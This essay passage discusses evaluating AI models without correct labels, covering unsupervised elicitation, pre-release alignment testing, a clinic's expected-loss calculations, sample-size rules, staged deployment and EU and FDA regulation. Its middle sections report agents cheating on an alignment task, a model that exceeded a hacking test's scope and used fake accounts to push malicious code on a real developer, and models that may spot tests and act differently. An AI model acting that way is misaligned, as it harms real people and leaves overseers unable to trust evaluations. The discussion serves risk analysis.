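AI agents now do some of this research themselves. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026) reports that agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% of the performance gap in an alignment task, far more than human researchers did, and also found ways to cheat. But calculating that percentage requires correct labels, which would be missing in the real case.

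### Agreement in place of labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, did without a teacher. Their algorithm looks for the set of labels that fits together best according to the pretrained model. The score of a set is

U = α · Σ log P(y_i | x_i, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

where y_i is the label of example x_i and α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term is high if the model could predict each label from the others. The second enforces simple rules, such as that two different answers to the same sum can't both be right.

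1. Choose a few examples, typically eight, and label them at random.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model considers most likely, given the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, change the labels involved to whichever consistent combination scores highest.
4. Keep the result if U has risen. If U has fallen, keep it only occasionally, and less and less often as the search goes on.
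5. Repeat, sometimes relabelling old examples, and finally train the model on the labels.

Step 4 lets the search escape a poor set of labels that no single change would improve. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 models on four tasks.

| Task | Trained on supplied labels | Trained on the model's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting false claims | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 78.1% | 77.0% |
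| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Telling whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post | 80.5% | 79.7% |

The supplied labels were correct, except on the third task, where they were individual people's judgements. On the fourth task, people were right only 60% of the time, so they could not have taught the model to be as accurate as it was.

Labels can also be consistent with each other and still wrong, as an example from Wen and colleagues helps show. It has four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. Labelling these false, true, false, true is consistent, but so is labelling them true, false, true, false. The algorithm selects the first set only because the pretrained model already associates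 harmlessness with honesty. If pretraining had created the opposite association, the algorithm would have selected the opposite labels.

Pretraining data can contain the same errors throughout. Medical books from before the 1980s consistently attributed stomach ulcers to stress and acid, because nobody had yet identified the bacterium that causes most of them. A model trained only on those books could label every claim about ulcers consistently and still get the cause wrong each time.

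The method also can't find a standard the model didn't learn in pretraining. Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, then asked the model which of two poems was better. The model did no better than guessing. The clinic's "Refer to hospital" category would pose the same problem.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) develops a theory of such methods. It shows that this algorithm, debate between models and repeated self-training all look, exactly or approximately, for the set of answers to which the pretrained model assigns the highest joint probability. It proves that this works if the pretrained model already approximates well whatever generates the correct answers. As with the assumptions behind the earlier guarantees, nobody can check this condition without some correct answers. Wen and colleagues would keep people involved to check that a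 model interprets its written principles as intended.

### Can developers rehearse the situations that matter most?

Some people expect values to generalize the way skills do. Human writing describes honesty and cruelty in millions of situations, so a model that has learned from it should recognise them in new ones, just as it can form sentences it has never seen. The coin experiments partly support this, because a little variety in training was enough to correct the agent's goal. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, alignment researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) considers most current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

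Others expect the opposite from much more capable systems. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI far superior to humans would very likely pursue the wrong goals. One reason to take this seriously is that the remedy for CoinRun requires training levels in which the two goals lead to different behaviour. A model may behave well because it has good values or because good behaviour earns rewards, and these motives lead to different behaviour only where it could misbehave without consequences. The most important case would be a real chance to escape human control. Developers can't safely offer a model that chance, and a model that recognises a staged one can earn the same reward with either motive.

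Developers do stage milder versions, such as the simulations described in Anthropic (2026), in which researchers looked for agentic misalignment in models from six companies. But there is some evidence that tests before release can miss serious problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines how Claude Mythos 5 behaved when the UK's AI Security Institute tested its hacking skills. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and its usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

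Anthropic acknowledged in an assessment of such cybersecurity incidents that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It tentatively credits a later improvement to new training environments. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they were aware of being tested. Cotra (2026) similarly argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' published results may only show that training taught the models to do well on those tests.

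The optimists' best answer is that training situations needn't match real ones exactly. Training with coins in the last fifth of the level prepared the agent for coins anywhere, so training with a range of staged temptations might prepare a model for a real one. The two sides disagree about whether the step from staged to real temptations is similarly small. It may be larger, because a coin looks the same wherever it is, while a capable model may be able to tell a test from reality.

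Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. It argues that severe misalignment pervading a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. For severe misalignment that depends on context, it makes the weaker claim that the expected harm is low. The report acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

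METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples missing from the public version.

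The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues based their agreement mainly on what the models could not yet do, so their agreement gives little reassurance about more capable models, even ones with the same safety training.

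## How much evidence to require before use

Nobody can rule out that a model will fail in a new place, so the clinic has to decide under uncertainty whether to rely on the model, carry on as before, or gather more evidence first. An expected-loss comparison estimates the average harm from each choice, weighting each possible outcome by its probability.

### Comparing the losses

The earlier calculation for the clinic treated all missed cases of pneumonia as equally bad, but a miss does less harm if someone catches it in time. Here, a miss that someone catches within days counts as 1 unit of harm, and a miss that nobody catches in time counts as c units. Ten people with pneumonia come in each week. This number and the others are invented.

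- **The nurse alone** misses three cases. She asks patients to come back if she is unsure about them, which catches two of the three, so her weekly loss is 2 + c.
- **With a working model**, she misses one case. She trusts the model and no longer asks patients to come back, so the loss is c.
- **With a failing model**, she misses six and again asks nobody to come back, so the loss is 6c.

If p is the probability that the model works, relying on it at once is better on average than leaving the nurse to decide alone if

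p · c + (1 − p) · 6c < 2 + c, which means c < 0.4/(1 − p)

When c is 1, the model needs to be more than 60% likely to work, as in the earlier calculation. When c is 10, it needs to be more than 96% likely to work, and when c is 100, more than 99.6%.

Suppose the clinic is planning for 100 weeks and thinks the model is 90% likely to work. It could spend the first 20 weeks following up patients to find out whether it does, which would add 1 unit a week to its loss. Assume for now that the follow-up always gives the right answer, though too late to help the patients in the test. Either the nurse or the model could be in charge during those weeks. The table gives the expected loss over the 100 weeks.

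| Choice | c = 1 | c = 3 | c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse alone throughout | 300 | 500 | 1,200 |
| Model at once, errors never counted | 150 | 450 | 1,500 |
| Model at once, errors counted for 20 weeks | 146 | 366 | 1,136 |
| Nurse decides for 20 weeks while the model runs silently | 176 | 376 | 1,076 |

An unchecked model is nearly the best choice when c, the harm from an unnoticed error, is 1, and the worst when c is 10. In all three columns, counting the errors is better than not counting them, whoever decides at first. The value of c mainly determines who should decide while the errors are being counted. The model should decide if c is below 4, and the nurse if it is above 4.

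Gathering evidence is not always worthwhile. If the model were less than 12.5% likely to work, or if follow-up cost more than about 7 units a week, the clinic would do better to leave the nurse in charge and skip the silent test.

### What a small test buys

The clinic can recognise a model this bad in less than twenty weeks. A working model misses one case in ten and a failing one misses six in ten. Suppose the clinic tests the model on one week's ten cases and accepts it if it misses no more than two. A working model passes 93% of the time and a failing one 1.2%. Even if the results take another four weeks and the nurse decides until then, the expected losses are 142, 344 and 1,048. Each is lower than every figure in the same column of the table, despite the small chance of a wrong verdict.

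Smaller differences take more cases to detect. The clinic would need about 250 cases to tell a model that misses 10% of cases from one that misses 15%, if it accepts a 5% chance of rejecting the better model and a 20% chance of accepting the worse one.

Rare failures require the most evidence. If a model fails at a rate r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

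r ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The limit is therefore about 10% after 30 trials and 1% after 300. When measuring how often a model misses pneumonia, only patients with pneumonia count as trials. If 5% of the people X-rayed have it, a 1% limit on the miss rate requires about 6,000 X-rays.

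A test that allows no failures will also reject many good models. A model that fails 0.5% of the time, half the permitted rate of 1%, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. The clinic could allow one failure, but it would then need about 474 trials to establish the same limit.

### Many trials in few places

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent, but trials in the same place usually aren't, because they share a machine, a nurse and a population. If a model passes 300 trials spread over three clinics, the 1% limit on its failure rate applies only if failures don't depend on the clinic. If the clinic entirely determines whether the model fails, as with the test strips, the 300 trials count as only three, and the failure rate across all clinics could be as high as 63%.

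Most cases are somewhere in between. With m trials in each place, statisticians estimate the number of independent trials that would be equally informative as

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

where ρ measures how similar the results within one place are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different places) to 1 (identical). Figure's robots made 420 attempts in 30 homes, or 14 per home on average. If ρ were 0.2, those attempts would be worth about 117 independent ones. Doubling the attempts in each home would raise this only to about 131, while doubling the number of homes would raise it to 233.

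A long test at one clinic is the right evidence for that clinic, as long as conditions there stay the same, but it is weak evidence when a company uses it to sell the model to a nearby clinic.

### A staged start

The clinic can give the model more responsibility as the evidence accumulates, so it doesn't have to choose between trusting the model completely and rejecting it.

The first step would be to run the model without showing the nurse its answers, so its mistakes can't harm anyone. To find cases that both she and the model missed, she could follow up a random one in ten of the patients she sends home and count each of them as ten. If two of them turn out to have pneumonia, she has probably sent home about 20 people with it. A silent run can't show how she will behave once she sees the model's answers, and in the example above, her trust made the failing model so harmful.

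At first, the clinic should use the model only for a narrow set of cases, such as adults with no record of tuberculosis who are X-rayed on the machine used in the test. These restrictions protect against differences that people can recognise in advance, but not against old scars in a patient whose tuberculosis nobody recorded. Each extension needs its own evidence, since 300 successes with adults don't establish a 1% limit on the failure rate for children.

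Within that domain, the model can pass doubtful cases to a person, using the detection and abstention methods above. Confident mistakes on ordinary-looking images will still get through, so a radiologist could also review a random sample of the confident answers. If 2% of these are wrong, reviewing ten a week will find a mistake about once every five weeks. The review would catch too few mistakes to protect most patients, but over time it would show how common they are.

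Limiting what the model can do may help even more. If the nurse decides first and the model can only add patients to the treatment list, even a failing model can't raise the number of misses above the nurse's own three. The worst weekly loss from misses then falls from 6c to 2 + c, so the clinic could start using the model even if c were very high. The model could still cause needless antibiotics and long drives, and the nurse may gradually become less careful because she expects it to catch her mistakes. Similarly, a software agent could propose closing a patient's file but leave the closing to a person.

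Monitoring can catch changes that occur after the test, such as a new supplier of test strips. If the clinic keeps confirming ten pneumonia cases a week, it could investigate whenever the model misses three or more. If the miss rate rose from 10% to 30%, this rule would detect the change within two weeks of results 85% of the time. It would also raise a false alarm about once every 14 weeks while the model was still working, so an alarm should lead to an investigation and not to automatic withdrawal. Some patients would be harmed before anyone knew of the change, because the results take weeks to arrive.

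Finally, before the clinic starts to depend on the model, it should write down the conditions for withdrawing it. Otherwise staff can keep using a doubtful tool out of habit, as may have happened at some of the hospitals that kept the original sepsis alarm. Withdrawal also requires a working alternative. If the nurse has left or is out of practice, switching the model off could do more harm than leaving it on.

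### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems for purposes listed in Annex III, and systems in products whose safety laws are listed in Annex I, if those products need an outside assessment. Annex I includes medical device law, so a model that diagnoses pneumonia would probably count as high-risk under the second category.

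In the European Commission's consolidated text, *Article 9* requires providers, usually the companies that develop the systems, to identify foreseeable risks and reduce them until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable". Before selling a system, they must test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The article doesn't set the thresholds, so a provider could choose a 1% miss rate and 300 trials, or a looser standard if it can show that this suits the system's purpose.

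*Article 10* deals most directly with missing data. Training and test data must be "sufficiently representative" and must reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use, as far as the intended purpose requires. Providers must also identify any gaps in the data that prevent compliance and work out how to address them. A provider that has only city hospital data but wants to sell to rural clinics has such a gap. It could collect rural data, or it could declare that the model is only for hospitals, which would remove the compliance gap but leave the clinics without a model.

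Under *Article 42*, the law presumes that a system meets the requirement about its setting if the provider trained and tested it on data reflecting that setting. If no such data exist, the presumption doesn't apply, and the provider has to show in some other way that the system meets the requirement.

*Article 15* requires providers to declare a system's accuracy in its instructions and to make it as resilient as possible to errors in its surroundings, for example with a backup plan. Systems that keep learning during use must have protection against feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs for later operations. The article doesn't require a separate accuracy figure for each kind of place. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the article's provisions on robustness.

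Articles 9, 10 and 15 don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. It attributes the delay to late technical standards and countries' slowness in setting up enforcement authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, has been published.

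Systems on the market before those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private clinic could therefore buy a 2027 model years later even if its provider had never met Article 10's requirements.

The Omnibus also lets providers of Annex I products, such as medical devices, test them in real conditions before sale, either alone or with a prospective user. With the required safeguards, a provider and a clinic could collect the missing evidence together through such tests.

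### US guidance on medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including software. Its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends that test data represent the intended patients and that companies report results for subgroups. These recommendations are not binding. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising the guidance is among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

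FDA's final guidance on planned changes, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), lets a company describe future updates when it first applies, along with how it will test them and what effects it expects. Once FDA has cleared the device, the company can make the covered changes without a new application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). A plan might cover adjusting the model's alert threshold to how common pneumonia is at each clinic. It would probably not cover extending a tool for hospital radiologists to nurses working alone, because that changes the device's intended use.

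Generative AI, which produces text or images, is harder to test because it can give so many different outputs. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for advice on medical devices that use it. Its discussion paper ranks these devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output would do. These criteria roughly match the two factors that made failure serious in the clinic's calculation, which were whether anyone catches a mistake in time and how bad it is if nobody does.

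### Unknown hazards on the road

Car makers must deal with hazards that nobody has thought of or recorded. ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers dangers that arise when nothing in the vehicle has broken, such as a camera mistaking a white lorry for bright sky. It sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. Engineers first reduce the known hazards, then look for unknown ones with simulations and varied road tests. They then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep watching for new hazards after the car goes on sale.

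Driving long distances without an accident is not a practical way to show that a self-driving car is safe. About one person dies for every 80 million miles driven on American roads. By the 3/n rule, a self-driving car would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse, and a major software update could make much of that evidence out of date. Deliberately searching for dangerous situations can reveal problems much sooner, but it cannot show that none are left, and the engineers who search may overlook the same things as the engineers who designed the car.

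The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Its approach would also suit the clinic, where asking retired doctors about old lung diseases might reveal a hazard that thousands of city X-rays would not.

### Protection or exclusion?

Supporters of strict requirements argue that companies will otherwise test where data are cheap to collect and sell everywhere. People in the least-studied places would then bear most of the risk, often without knowing it. Requiring companies to look for gaps in their data at least makes them find out whom they have left out.

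Critics reply that such rules can deprive the same people of useful tools. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues that generative AI could expand care in underserved communities, and that a framework poorly calibrated "in either direction" could delay patients' access to it. The Chamber's members include device manufacturers, which have a financial interest in lighter rules, but this doesn't make the argument wrong. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, contends that the EU's Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus mostly provided more time. *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the FDA's discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice.

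The critics are right that testing costs fall most heavily on small clinics. If confirming one case costs €100, a test with 300 cases costs €30,000. That is 30 cents per patient for a hospital with 100,000 patients a year, but €15 per patient for a clinic with 2,000. If the company selling the product has to pay, it may restrict the product to hospitals.

Thirty similar clinics could share the work by contributing ten cases each, at €1,000 per clinic. This would show more about how the model's performance varies between clinics than 300 cases from one clinic. Ten cases are enough to expose a model that fails badly at a clinic but too few to reveal a modest problem there, so each clinic would still need to monitor the model afterwards.

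Article 9 of the law requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, but it also leaves open whether to judge that risk on its own or against the care that patients get now. Comparing with current care would allow useful tools in villages that have no nurse. But a regulator that did this everywhere could approve worse tools for poorer places and reduce the pressure to send nurses there.

There is little direct evidence yet on whether the EU's rules will do more to protect places without training data or to exclude them, because Articles 9, 10 and 15 won't apply to any system before December 2027.
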